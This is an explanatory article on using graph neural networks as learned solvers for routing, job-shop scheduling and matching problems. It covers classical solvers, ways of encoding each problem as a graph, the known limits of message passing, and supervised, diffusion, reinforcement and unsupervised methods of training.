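# Graph neural networks as learned solvers for routing, scheduling and matching problems

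## The problems, the classical solvers and the idea of learning one

Combinatorial optimization is the study of choosing the best option from a finite but usually enormous set, such as the shortest of all possible delivery routes or the quickest of all possible production schedules. For most of the field's history, people wrote the algorithms by hand. Since about 2015, researchers have also trained neural networks to make some or all of the choices. Routes, schedules and pairings are easy to draw as graphs, which are points joined by lines, so many of these networks are graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute directly on graphs. A learned solver is a program whose choices come from a trained network, a classical solver is a hand-designed algorithm, and an instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as a particular set of cities. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and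 colleagues (2026) counted 344 learned methods up to November 2025 for vehicle routing alone.

### Four problems

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip through a set of addresses, such as a delivery van's stops. In graph terms, the addresses are nodes, and every pair of nodes has an edge weighted by the distance between them. A solution is a tour, a cycle that passes through each node exactly once. Trying every tour quickly becomes impractical, since ten addresses allow 181,440 different round trips and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Most experiments with learned solvers use the Euclidean version, in which the nodes are points in a square and distances are measured in straight lines.

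The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a packing problem to routing, because each vehicle can carry only a limited load. Vidal (2020), in *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP*, defines it as finding up to a given number of routes that start and end at a depot, visit each customer once, keep each route's total demand within the vehicle's capacity, and minimize the total distance. Suppose each van holds ten crates and four customers order six, six, four and four. Two vans are enough only if each carries one order of six and one of four. Putting the two orders of four in the same van would require a third van, even if those customers live next door to each other, because the two orders of six don't fit in one van.

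In job-shop scheduling, each job is a fixed sequence of operations. Every operation needs a particular machine for a known time, and a machine handles one operation at a time. The usual goal is to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. Suppose job A needs the lathe for three hours and then the drill for two, while job B needs the drill for two hours and then the lathe for four. B can start on the drill straight away, and the last job finishes after seven hours if A goes first on the lathe or after eleven if B does.

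Bipartite matching pairs members of two groups, such as drivers and riders, using each member at most once. In the minimum-cost version, the assignment problem, every possible pair has a cost. For example, driver 1 might be two minutes from rider A and three from rider B, while driver 2 is four minutes from A and nine from B. Pairing the closest two first gives 2 + 9 = 11 minutes of driving, while the other pairing gives 3 + 4 = 7 minutes.

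### Hardness and the classical solvers

The TSP, the CVRP and job-shop scheduling are NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which is roughly the set of yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Is there a tour under 100 km?" is such a question, because a computer can quickly add up the length of a proposed tour. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The known exact algorithms have running times that grow exponentially with instance size. The Held–Karp algorithm, a classic exact method for the TSP, needs on the order of 2ⁿn² steps for n cities, which is about 420 million at 20 cities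 and nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ at 50. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) used it to produce optimal tours of up to 20 cities as training data.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many large instances are much easier to solve. Concorde, the best-known exact program for the TSP, has found optimal tours for all 110 instances in the standard TSPLIB collection, according to its home page, *Concorde TSP Solver*. The largest has 85,900 cities and took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. General-purpose solvers have also kept improving. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s for mixed-integer linear programming, which can express many of these problems. Part of that comes from faster hardware, but a learned solver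 that beat classical solvers some years ago may not beat current ones.

Bipartite matching differs in that it can be solved in polynomial time when the whole instance is known from the start (the offline case). The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds an optimal assignment, and good implementations need on the order of n³ steps for n drivers and n riders. A neural network cannot improve on an optimal assignment, but it might be faster on very large instances or estimate costs that nobody knows in advance. Learning may also help in the online case, where riders arrive one by one and the dispatcher must commit a driver before knowing who will ask next.

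For the NP-hard problems the main divide among classical solvers is between exact solvers and heuristics. An exact solver, if it runs to the end, returns a solution together with a proof that no better one exists. A heuristic looks for a good solution and offers no proof. (Approximation algorithms sit in between: Christofides' algorithm for the TSP guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct way.)

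A solver usually proves that a tour is optimal by closing the gap between the length of the best tour it has found and a lower bound on the length of any tour. Suppose it has found a tour of 100 km and proved that no tour can be shorter than 98 km. Its tour is then at most about 2% too long, and it works on both numbers until they meet. To get the lower bound, the solver relaxes the problem, for instance by letting an edge be "half in" the tour, which produces a linear program that computers can solve quickly. It then tightens the relaxation with cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real tour satisfies but many fractional solutions violate. Where fractions remain, it branches, solving once with an edge forced in and once with it forced out, and drops any branch whose lower bound is greater than the length of the best tour found. Concorde works this way for the symmetric TSP,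 where the distance is the same in both directions. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi apply the same method to any problem that a user can write as linear constraints on whole-number variables.

Constraint programming is another exact approach, and a common choice for job shops. Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, describe it as a complete enumeration of the possible assignments, kept manageable by propagation. Each constraint removes values that can no longer occur, which lets other constraints remove more. Whenever the solver finds a solution, it adds a constraint that the next one must be better. When no assignments are left to try, the last solution found is optimal.

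Learned routing solvers are most often compared with two heuristics, LKH-3 and HGS. LKH is a local search that starts from a complete tour and repeatedly exchanges a few edges for better ones. It saves time by considering only a short list of promising neighbours for each city. *Reinforced Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun Algorithms for the Traveling Salesman Problems* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes LKH-3 as an extension that handles many variants of the TSP. HGS, short for hybrid genetic search, maintains a population of CVRP solutions. It combines two parents into a new solution, improves it by local search and adds it to the population. Vidal attributes the performance of HGS partly to allowing solutions with overloaded vehicles, at a penalty, during the search and to favouring solutions that differ from the rest of the population.

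### Why learn a solver at all

Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost (2018), in *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of a delivery company in Montreal. Its customers change every day, but many are downtown, few are on top of Mont Royal, and the streets follow a grid. The company only needs to solve its own TSPs, not all possible ones. Nobody can write down what makes a TSP typical of Montreal, and even a good description would not tell a programmer how to exploit that structure. But the company can train a model on its record of past instances.

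The best argument for learning a solver, and the one most others depend on, is that it can be trained once and then used on many similar instances. Dai, Khalil and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs*, observe that classical algorithms seldom exploit the fact that the same kind of instance keeps recurring, and that a company may be willing to run a long computation in advance if it makes later decisions faster. Training serves as this advance computation. Afterwards the network needs only a modest amount of arithmetic per instance, which graphics processors do in parallel, and this matters when an answer is due in milliseconds. A learned solver must also perform noticeably better than simple rules that are already very fast, such as driving to the nearest unvisited customer.

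Another argument for learning a solver is that designing a good heuristic takes specialized knowledge and a lot of trial and error, and for some problems nobody has done that work. This is a fair argument for an unusual scheduling problem with awkward side constraints. It is much weaker for the TSP and the CVRP, which dominate the research on learned routing solvers even though people have already spent decades developing heuristics for them. Peng, Choi and Xu (2020), in *Graph Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, make the related claim that one learning method can serve several problems, while a handcrafted algorithm is unlikely to carry over from one problem to another. The first half has support, since Dai and colleagues used a single framework for the TSP and two graph problems unrelated to routing. The second half seems too strong, because LKH-3 and the HGS family each handle many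 variants, though all within routing.

A learned solver is normally a heuristic, so it comes without a proof of optimality. Its performance also depends on its training distribution, the source of its training instances. Bengio and colleagues expected such solvers to fail on instances too far from that distribution, but noted that classical algorithms also tend to suit some kinds of instance better than others. One way to keep the proof is to put the network inside an exact solver. Gasse, Chetelat and colleagues (2019) trained a network to choose which variable a branch-and-bound solver should branch on next. A poor choice slows the solver, but the final answer is still optimal.

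### Message passing and "graph convolution"

A GNN keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every node. At the start, the vector holds raw facts such as a city's coordinates or an operation's duration. The network then updates the vectors in rounds of message passing. In each round, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors and combines the sum with its own vector, using a transformation whose weights are learned in training. All nodes do this at the same time and with the same weights. After one round, a node's vector reflects its immediate neighbours. After two, it also reflects their neighbours, and each further round extends this by one more step. Dai and colleagues give four as a typical number of rounds. Finally, another small network turns the vectors into scores, such as how promising it is to visit a city next.

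A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the cities leaves the result unchanged, as it should. Because all nodes share the same weights, a network trained on 20 cities will also run on 2,000, though it may not perform well at that size.

The term "graph convolutional network" (GCN) can be confusing because it has a strict and a loose sense. Strictly, it means the kind of layer that Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2016. That layer applies one shared, learned transformation to every neighbourhood and weights the neighbours by a fixed rule based only on how many neighbours each node has. *Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2020) follows this usage and lists the GCN as one GNN among several. The strict layer is a poor fit for a TSP in which every city is a neighbour of every other. Kipf and Welling's rule also counts a node as its own neighbour, so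 every city would compute the same average over all cities, and their vectors would be identical after a single layer. Avoiding this requires either a sparser graph or a network that can give near cities more weight than far ones.

People use "graph convolutional" loosely for almost any message-passing network. Gasse and colleagues use it for a network on a graph that links the variables of an optimization problem to its constraints. Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019) use it in the title of *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, but their layer also keeps a vector for every edge and uses it as a gate that sets how much of each neighbour's vector gets through. Ba and colleagues list this network simply as "GCN", although it is one only in the loose sense. Attention-based networks, the basis of many recent routing solvers, calculate a weight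 for each pair of nodes from the two nodes' vectors. That amounts to message passing over a fully connected graph, with weights that depend on the instance.

### Early history

The idea is older than deep learning. Hopfield and Tank (1985), in *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, simulated a network of analog neurons whose "energy" rose with the length of the tour and with every violated constraint, so that letting the network settle could produce a short valid tour. Smith (1999), in *Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, recounts that for ten cities, 16 of 20 runs ended in a valid tour and about half found one of the two shortest; for thirty cities, Hopfield and Tank could not find settings that gave valid tours. Wilson and Pawley repeated the ten-city experiment in 1988 and got only 15 valid tours out of 100 runs, barely better than random ones, which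 considerably reduced enthusiasm for the approach. Cappart and colleagues suggest that these early networks had limited success because researchers mostly applied them to one instance at a time instead of training them over a set of instances. That changed in 2015, when Vinyals and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a million solved examples to output a tour one city at a time, by "pointing" at positions in the input. Their pointer network read the cities as a sequence. In 2017 Dai and colleagues replaced the sequence with a graph embedding, a GNN that scores each node as a candidate for the next addition to a partial solution, and trained it by trial and error, without solved examples. In 2019 Joshi and colleagues returned to solved examples, using optimal tours from Concorde, and dropped the step-by-step construction. Building on an earlier attempt by Nowak and colleagues, they used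 graph convolutions, in the loose sense, to score every edge of the TSP graph at once.

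## Writing the problem as a graph and building the network

Joshi, Laurent and Bresson's network scored the edges of a graph whose nodes were cities, which is the natural choice for a tour. The graph is less obvious for other problems. The choice matters because a GNN passes information only along the graph's edges and cannot use anything the encoding leaves out.

### From problem to graph

In the TSP's complete graph, which has an edge for every pair of cities, each node stores its city's two coordinates and each edge stores its length. The CVRP adds a node for the depot and stores each customer's demand in that customer's node. A complete graph on 100 cities has 4,950 edges, but one on 10,000 cities has almost 50 million, and a network that keeps a vector for every edge soon runs out of memory. Many solvers therefore keep only the edges from each city to its k nearest neighbours. With k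 = 20, a graph of 10,000 cities has at most 200,000 edges. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, say this lets the network handle larger instances and learn faster, because it has fewer edges to choose from. However, the best tour may use an edge that has been removed.

The 2019 network of Joshi and colleagues avoids that risk. It keeps all the edges and attaches a label to each: 1 if the cities are among the 20 nearest neighbours, 2 for the link from a city to itself, and 0 otherwise. The label is a hint about where to look, since a tour mostly connects cities that are close together. (On 20-city instances it gives no hint at all, because every other city is among the nearest 20.)

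Job-shop scheduling problems are usually represented as a disjunctive graph, which Smit, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in most of the work they surveyed in *Graph Neural Networks for Job Shop Scheduling Problems*. Its nodes are the operations, plus a dummy start and a dummy end that take no time. Fixed arcs run from each operation to the next one in the same job. An undirected arc joins any two operations that need the same machine, and choosing its direction decides which one goes first. A solution directs all of these arcs without creating a cycle, since a cycle would make an operation wait for itself. The makespan is then the total duration of the operations on the longest path from start to end.

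The lathe-and-drill example above has two undecided arcs, one per machine. Pointing the lathe's arc from A to B and the drill's from B to A gives the seven-hour schedule, while reversing both creates a cycle. If ten jobs each visit ten machines once, there are 450 undecided arcs, and with 100 jobs and 20 machines there are 99,000. Some researchers add a node for each machine and link it to its operations. If these links replace the undecided arcs, the larger problem needs only 2,000 links, one per operation.

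In a matching graph, drivers are the nodes on one side, riders are the nodes on the other, and a weighted edge joins each possible pair. The two drivers and two riders in the earlier example give four edges, with weights 2, 3, 4 and 9.

When a problem has no natural graph, a solver can build one from the problem's integer program, which minimizes a linear cost under linear constraints on whole-number variables. Each variable and each constraint becomes a node. An edge links a variable to every constraint that contains it, with the variable's coefficient as the weight. Gasse and colleagues used this kind of graph for their branching network. In this form, the same matching problem has four variables, one for each driver-rider pair, equal to 1 if the solution uses that pair and 0 if not. It also has four constraints, which require each driver and each rider to be in exactly one pair. Every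 variable appears in two constraints, so the graph has eight nodes and eight edges, and the costs are now on the variable nodes instead of the edges. This encoding works for almost any problem, but it hides structure, such as which constraints came from drivers and which from riders.

### The layers

Once there is a graph, the network updates its vectors layer by layer. The layer behind the strict sense of "graph convolutional network" comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, who tested it mainly on sorting the documents of a citation network by subject. In matrix form it is

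H′ = ReLU(D⁻¹ᐟ² A D⁻¹ᐟ² H W)

Each row of H is the current vector of one node, and H′ holds the new vectors. A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and also on the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour. D is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of neighbours, itself included. W contains the shared weights that training adjusts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node i, the formula amounts to

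hᵢ′ = ReLU(W Σⱼ hⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ))

where the sum runs over i and its neighbours, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the entries of D for the two nodes. Kipf and Welling chose this scaling because a close variant can make the numbers explode or vanish over many layers.

For example, a ring of four nodes, A–B–C–D–A, holds the numbers 1, 4, 10 and 7, and W is 1. Every node has three neighbours counting itself, so each new number is a plain average. A becomes (1 + 4 + 7)/3 = 4, B becomes (4 + 1 + 10)/3 = 5, C becomes (10 + 4 + 7)/3 = 7 and D becomes (7 + 10 + 1)/3 = 6. A's new number does not depend on C, which is two steps away. In a second layer, A becomes (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5, which does depend on C because the 5 and the 6 each include a third of C's original 10. If C had started at 1, A would be 3 after the second layer.

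The example also shows that repeated averaging makes neighbouring nodes more and more alike. The four numbers were between 1 and 10 at the start, between 4 and 7 after one layer, and between 5 and 6 after two. This may do little harm when linked documents tend to share a subject, but it is a drawback for a routing network, which has to pick out a few edges from many similar ones. The layer is also poor at using distances and edge directions. The matrix A can hold a fixed weight for each edge, but the layer cannot learn how to use that weight, and Smit and colleagues point out that it does not naturally support edge features or directed graphs such as the disjunctive graph.

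In the 2019 network of Joshi and colleagues, each layer updates both the node vectors x and the edge vectors e:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + ReLU(BN(W₁xᵢ + Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ ⊙ W₂xⱼ))

ηᵢⱼ = sig(eᵢⱼ) / (Σₖ sig(eᵢₖ) + ε)

eᵢⱼ′ = eᵢⱼ + ReLU(BN(W₃eᵢⱼ + W₄xᵢ + W₅xⱼ))

Here j and k run over the neighbours of i, and each layer has its own learned matrices W₁ to W₅. BN is batch normalization, which rescales the numbers to a standard range and makes deep networks easier to train. The sigmoid function, sig, maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

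The edge gate η is a vector, so it can let one part of a neighbour's vector through and block another. At each position in the vector, the gates on a node's edges add up to almost exactly 1, so each gate value is roughly that neighbour's share of the total weight. The edge vector that sets the gate depends on the distance and on both cities, and it changes from layer to layer. The leading xᵢ is a residual connection, which adds the layer's result to the node's old vector instead of replacing that vector. Joshi and colleagues consider this essential for training so many layers, and it also keeps a node's own information from being lost.

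In the ring example, suppose A is close to B and far from D, and the gates are 0.8 on the edge to B and 0.2 on the edge to D. With every W equal to 1 and no batch normalization, A's new number is 1 + (1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7) = 6.6. Swapping the gates gives 8.4. Kipf and Welling's layer gives 4 in both cases.

The full network first turns each city's coordinates into a vector of 300 numbers. Each edge also gets a vector of 300 numbers, half computed from the distance and half from the neighbour label. The vectors then pass through 30 gated layers, whose matrices hold about 13.5 million weights in total. A classifier, an ordinary neural network with three layers of the same width, takes each edge's last vector and computes the probability that the edge belongs to the optimal tour. The result is a heat map, a table with a score for every edge. Joshi and colleagues found that smaller networks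 came about as close to optimal as the full network on small instances, but that larger instances needed the extra capacity. In their 2020 version, the classifier uses the vectors of the edge's two cities and the average over all cities, and does not directly use the edge's own vector.

Attention weights neighbours, as the gate does, but with a different formula. In a graph attention network, a small learned function gives each neighbour a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This exaggerates differences, so scores of 2, 4 and 6 become weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, whereas the sigmoid gate would turn them into 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The gate seems a good fit for the TSP because each city has two neighbours on a tour, and the gate can easily give two edges high weights at once. Joshi and colleagues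 found that the gate performed slightly better than attention and used less memory, but they describe the test as brief, so it's weak evidence against attention.

An attention weight is a single number that scales a neighbour's whole vector, so attention networks usually run several sets of weights, called heads, side by side. In the basic version, the weights depend only on the two nodes' vectors, so a routing network has to work out distances from coordinates. The network can handle direction by leaving out the weight for any arc that points the wrong way.

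### What message passing cannot compute

Training cannot fix some failures, because they come from the design of the network. The best-known limit involves the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure from 1968 for checking whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, a node's new colour records its old colour together with the collection of its neighbours' colours. If the two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of any colour, they are different, but if the numbers agree, the test is inconclusive. A message-passing layer updates vectors in much the same way, but it may lose information. As Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026) recall in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, other researchers proved in 2018 and 2019 that if the test cannot tell two graphs apart,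 neither can an ordinary message-passing network. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), a popular choice for job shops, can tell apart the same graphs as the test by adding up the neighbours' vectors and passing the result through a small neural network.

The standard example is a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes with two neighbours each, so all nodes keep the same colour. But the largest matching has three edges in the hexagon and only two in the triangles. The failure can be more serious for integer programs, where one program may have a solution and the other none. For example, a program can give each node a variable that must be 0 or 1 and require the two variables on each edge to add up to 1. Alternating zeros and ones solve this on the hexagon, but the triangles have no solution because values cannot alternate around a loop of three. The test cannot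 distinguish the two variable–constraint graphs, so a message-passing network gives the same output for both programs.

This limit assumes that the nodes start out alike, so it mostly doesn't apply to the TSP, where cities have different coordinates. Even without coordinates, distances can be enough. Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) proved in *Three iterations of (d-1)-WL test…* that for a complete graph of points in the plane, three rounds of the test on distances alone determine the whole layout, up to shifting, rotating and reflecting the map. The first round records each point's distances to all the others, and these lists together give each point's distance from the centre of mass. For each point, the second round pairs its distance to every other point with that other point's distance from the centre. The third provides enough information to fix two reference points and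 place the rest one by one.

The proof needs all the distances. *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions* (2022) gives an example showing that two different layouts can look identical when the graph has only short edges, although including more distant neighbours is usually enough to separate them. This is a good reason to keep the coordinates in a solver that uses a nearest-neighbour graph. However, rotating the map changes the coordinates but not the best tour, and the network has to learn this from data. Telling two maps apart is also much easier than finding the shortest tour on either.

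Depth is another limit, because each layer extends a node's reach by only one step. On a complete graph, one layer reaches every node. But suppose 10,000 cities lie at random in a square and each exchanges messages only with its 20 nearest neighbours. Those neighbours typically lie within 2.5% of the square's side, so crossing the square takes roughly 40 steps, and a 30-layer network cannot carry information from one side to the other.

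A network deep enough to pass information between any two nodes can still be too narrow to pass enough of it. If a single edge joins the two halves of a graph, d layers with vectors of w numbers can carry at most d × w numbers across it in either direction. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) derives lower bounds on depth and width from results of this kind in distributed computing. For a network of fixed width, approximating a shortest path or a minimum spanning tree to within any constant factor can require a depth that grows roughly as the square root of the number of nodes n, even when any two nodes are only about log n steps apart. Checking whether a given set of edges forms a tour through all nodes needs a depth that grows as a slightly smaller power of n. For the minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge, the depth must grow almost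 as n².

These bounds hold even if every node has a unique identifier and each layer can compute any function of its inputs, so coordinates cannot lift them just by making the nodes distinguishable. Random numbers might lift them, because Loukas assumes that the nodes have no access to any. The bounds apply to networks without a final step that pools all the node vectors. Most importantly, they describe the worst case. For each problem, the network fails on some graphs, but these need not resemble a delivery map, and a complete graph of cities has no narrow crossing. Loukas also proved that message passing can compute anything that a computer can, given unique identifiers, sufficiently powerful layers, unlimited width and at least as many layers as the longest distance between two nodes.

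A network may also produce valid but poor solutions. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, studied how close to optimal a GNN can guarantee to get. They assume that no node has more than Δ neighbours, that the number of layers does not grow with the graph, and that each node's only input feature is its number of neighbours. Under these conditions, no GNN can guarantee a vertex cover less than twice the optimal size. For the minimum dominating set, the smallest set such that every node is in it or next to a member, the best guarantee is Δ + 1 times the optimum, which selecting every node already achieves.

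There is no guarantee for maximum matching, which means forming as many pairs as possible. In a ring, all nodes are alike, so the network treats all edges alike and must select either all of them or none. Selecting all would put each node in two pairs, so the only valid choice is to select none. This failure comes from the network's limits rather than the problem's difficulty, since maximum matching has a polynomial-time algorithm (the paper's introduction wrongly calls the problem NP-hard).

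Sato and colleagues show that a GNN can come arbitrarily close to the maximum matching in a two-sided graph if each node is marked with its side. A dispatcher always knows which nodes are drivers and which are riders. But the proof requires a fixed limit on the number of neighbours per node, which a graph joining every driver to every rider does not have. The result also concerns only the number of pairs, not their weights. None of these results gives an approximation ratio for the TSP.

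Random numbers can help where there are no sides to mark. In *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020) gave each node a new random value every time the network ran. This distinguishes the triangles from the hexagon because, barring a coincidence, a node's own value reappears three steps away only in a triangle. For graphs with at most Δ neighbours per node, they proved that some choice of weights lets the network get arbitrarily close to the maximum matching with high probability. For dominating sets, the approximation factor falls from Δ + 1 to just above 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(Δ + 1). When Δ = 9, it falls from 10 to about 2.9.

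Sato and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights by training networks to recognize which nodes belong to a triangle in random graphs where every node has three neighbours. They measured how often the network ranks a triangle node above a node outside any triangle, so guessing scores 0.5. Kipf and Welling's GCN scored exactly 0.5 without random values and 0.855 with them. With random values, it also scored 0.877 on graphs of 100 nodes after training on graphs of 20. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that random values help here because they come from the same distribution whatever the size of the graph, whereas numbering the nodes would give the network numbers that were absent from its training data.

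Loukas had less success with random labels. A network with fixed identifiers detected four-node cycles exactly on small graphs, but it failed to generalize when the identifiers changed from graph to graph. Gonon and colleagues proved that message passing with random values can, with high probability, approximate practically any function on graphs of one fixed size, as long as the function does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. But they too warn that random values may harm generalization, probably because the network fits the particular values used in training. They suggest averaging the output over several draws, which would multiply the running time by the number of draws.

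## Training the network: from solved examples, from reward or from a cost formula

The weights in a network's layers start as random numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's output is. The gradient of the loss, written ∇, shows how a small change in each weight affects the loss, and training repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss can come from optimal solutions, from the lengths of tours the network has built, or from a formula applied directly to the network's scores.

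### Solved examples

In supervised training, a classical solver first solves a large set of instances, and the network learns to reproduce the answers. For their 2019 network, Joshi and colleagues generated a million random instances at each of three sizes (20, 50 and 100 cities) and ran Concorde on all of them. For an edge to which the network gives probability p, the loss is the weighted cross-entropy:

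−w₁ log p, if the edge is in the optimal tour

−w₀ log(1 − p), if it is not

Either expression is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and grows without limit when it is confident and wrong.

The weights w₁ and w₀ compensate for how few edges belong to a tour. For 100 cities the heat map has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, and only 200 of them belong to the tour (100 edges, each listed in both directions). Without weights, a network could get a fairly low loss by giving every edge a probability of 0.02. Joshi and colleagues set w₁ = n²/(2 × 2n) and w₀ = n²/(2 × (n² − 2n)). With n = 100, that gives 10,000/400 = 25 for tour edges and 10,000/19,600 ≈ 0.51 for the rest, so the 200 tour entries and the 9,800 others each have a total weight of 5,000.

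As a side effect, the scores are no longer true probabilities. The loss now weights an error on a tour edge 49 times as heavily as an error on any other edge, so it is lowest when an edge with an even chance of being in the tour scores 0.98 and one with a 2% chance scores 0.5. The ranking of the edges doesn't change, but any search that multiplies the scores together uses distorted numbers.

A network that builds the tour step by step gives every unvisited city a probability at each step, and the loss is −log of the probability of the city that comes next in the optimal tour. Training usually uses teacher forcing, which means it continues from the optimal partial tour even if the network would have chosen another city. This makes training stable, but the network gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

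### Diffusion: learning to repair a tour

Scoring all edges at once works badly when an instance has two very different tours of almost equal length. If the training labels could contain either tour, the best scores for edges that appear in only one of them are near one half, and the heat map blends the two tours. *DIFUSCO* (Sun and Yang, 2023) addresses this with diffusion, a technique best known from image generators.

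One training method represents the optimal tour as a vector with a 1 for each edge in the tour and a 0 for every other edge. It then corrupts the vector by flipping entries at random over 1,000 steps, with the chance of a flip rising from 0.01% per step to 2%. With 50 cities there are 1,225 possible edges. After 100 steps, about 10% of the entries differ from the original, so the vector lacks about five of the 50 tour edges and has about 115 false ones. After all 1,000 steps, each entry is as random as a coin flip. The network receives the cities, a corrupted vector and the step number, and predicts the original vector. Its tasks therefore range from correcting a few entries to solving the instance from scratch.

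The loss is an upper bound on the negative log probability that the process produces the optimal tour. It compares the network's prediction of the previous, slightly cleaner vector with the correct distribution, which Bayes' theorem gives when the original tour is known.

To solve a new instance, the program sets each entry by coin flip and has the network correct the entries repeatedly, typically in 50 steps instead of 1,000. The first steps tend to settle on one of the competing tours, and later steps can make the remaining edges agree with it. A different random start may lead to a different tour. Sun and Yang found that four attempts of 20 steps each did about as well as 1,024 attempts of one step, in less than an eighteenth of the time. Flipping entries also worked better than adding continuous (Gaussian) noise when there were more than five steps.

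Diffusion models are trained on a different task but still need solved examples. Sun and Yang used Concorde to label instances with 50 and 100 cities, and LKH-3 to label those with 500 to 10,000 cities.

### Reward

Reinforcement learning needs no solved examples. The network builds tours by sampling one city after another, and training makes short tours more likely. The quantity to minimize is the expected length J = Σ p(π) L(π), where the sum runs over all possible tours π, L(π) is a tour's length and p(π) is the probability that the network builds it. Nobody can add up all the tours, but since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient is an average that sampling can estimate. The resulting method is called REINFORCE:

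∇J = E[(L(π) − b) ∇log p(π)]

E is the average over tours sampled from the network. The term ∇log p(π) is the change in the weights that would make tour π more likely. Since p(π) is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, its logarithm is a sum with one term per choice. The baseline b is a length to compare the tour with. If b is 7.8 and the sampled tour has length 7.6, the factor in brackets is −0.2, and a step against the gradient makes that tour more likely. For a tour of length 8.1, the factor is +0.3, and the step makes the tour less likely.

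Without a baseline, every tour would have a positive factor, and training would lower the probability of every sampled tour, with a stronger push against long ones. Subtracting b makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇log p(π) is zero. One option for b is the tour length predicted by a second network, the critic. Another is the greedy rollout baseline, the length of the tour that an earlier copy of the network builds by always choosing the city with the highest probability. In their 2020 experiments, Joshi and colleagues got better results with the rollout than with a critic, though they hadn't tuned the critic separately. A third option is to build one tour from each starting city and use their average length. This shared baseline comes from POMO, an attention-based solver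 from 2020, and *SPACE* (2026) still uses it to train one network on 12 routing problems.

REINFORCE computes a reward only when the tour is complete and applies it to every choice in the tour. If a tour has 99 good choices and one terrible one, training may therefore make all 100 less likely. Averaging this out takes many samples, and the problem gets worse as tours get longer.

The 2017 solver of Dai and colleagues learned from reward using Q-learning, in which the network estimates each action's value-to-go, the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting optimally. Scheduling solvers mostly use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the network's action probabilities.

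### A cost formula

Min, Bai and Gomes (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning for Solving the Travelling Salesman Problem*, avoid both labels and sampled tours. Their method, UTSP, calculates a cost directly from the network's output, using a formula smooth enough to differentiate. The network fills in a table T with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. Each column adds up to 1, so Tᵢₜ can be read as the probability that city i comes at position t. The heat map follows from neighbouring columns:

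Hᵢⱼ = Σₜ Tᵢₜ Tⱼ,ₜ₊₁

where the position after the last one is the first. If city A is certain to come first, and B and C each have a 50% chance of coming second, these two columns add 0.5 to the edge from A to B and 0.5 to the edge from A to C. If every row and column of T has a single 1, H is exactly one valid tour. The loss is

λ₁ Σᵢ (Σₜ Tᵢₜ − 1)² + λ₂ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ + Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ

The last term, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between cities i and j, is the expected length of the trip if one draws the city for each position independently. Minimizing this term alone would put the same city at every position, for a length of zero. The middle term penalizes going from a city to itself, but the trip could still alternate between the two closest cities. The first term prevents this by penalizing any city whose expected number of visits is not 1. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

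A low penalty doesn't guarantee a valid tour. A table with 1/n in every cell satisfies the first condition perfectly but doesn't single out any tour. UTSP therefore still needs a search to produce its final tour. *Structure As Search* (2025) builds on the same idea but produces valid tours without a search.

The original table also ties the network to one problem size, because it needs one column per city. Min and Gomes (2024), in *On Size and Hardness Generalization in Unsupervised Learning*, instead fixed the number of columns and applied the penalties to the rows and columns of H. This let them train on 2,000 cities and test on 1,000, with only 5,000 unlabelled training instances per size.

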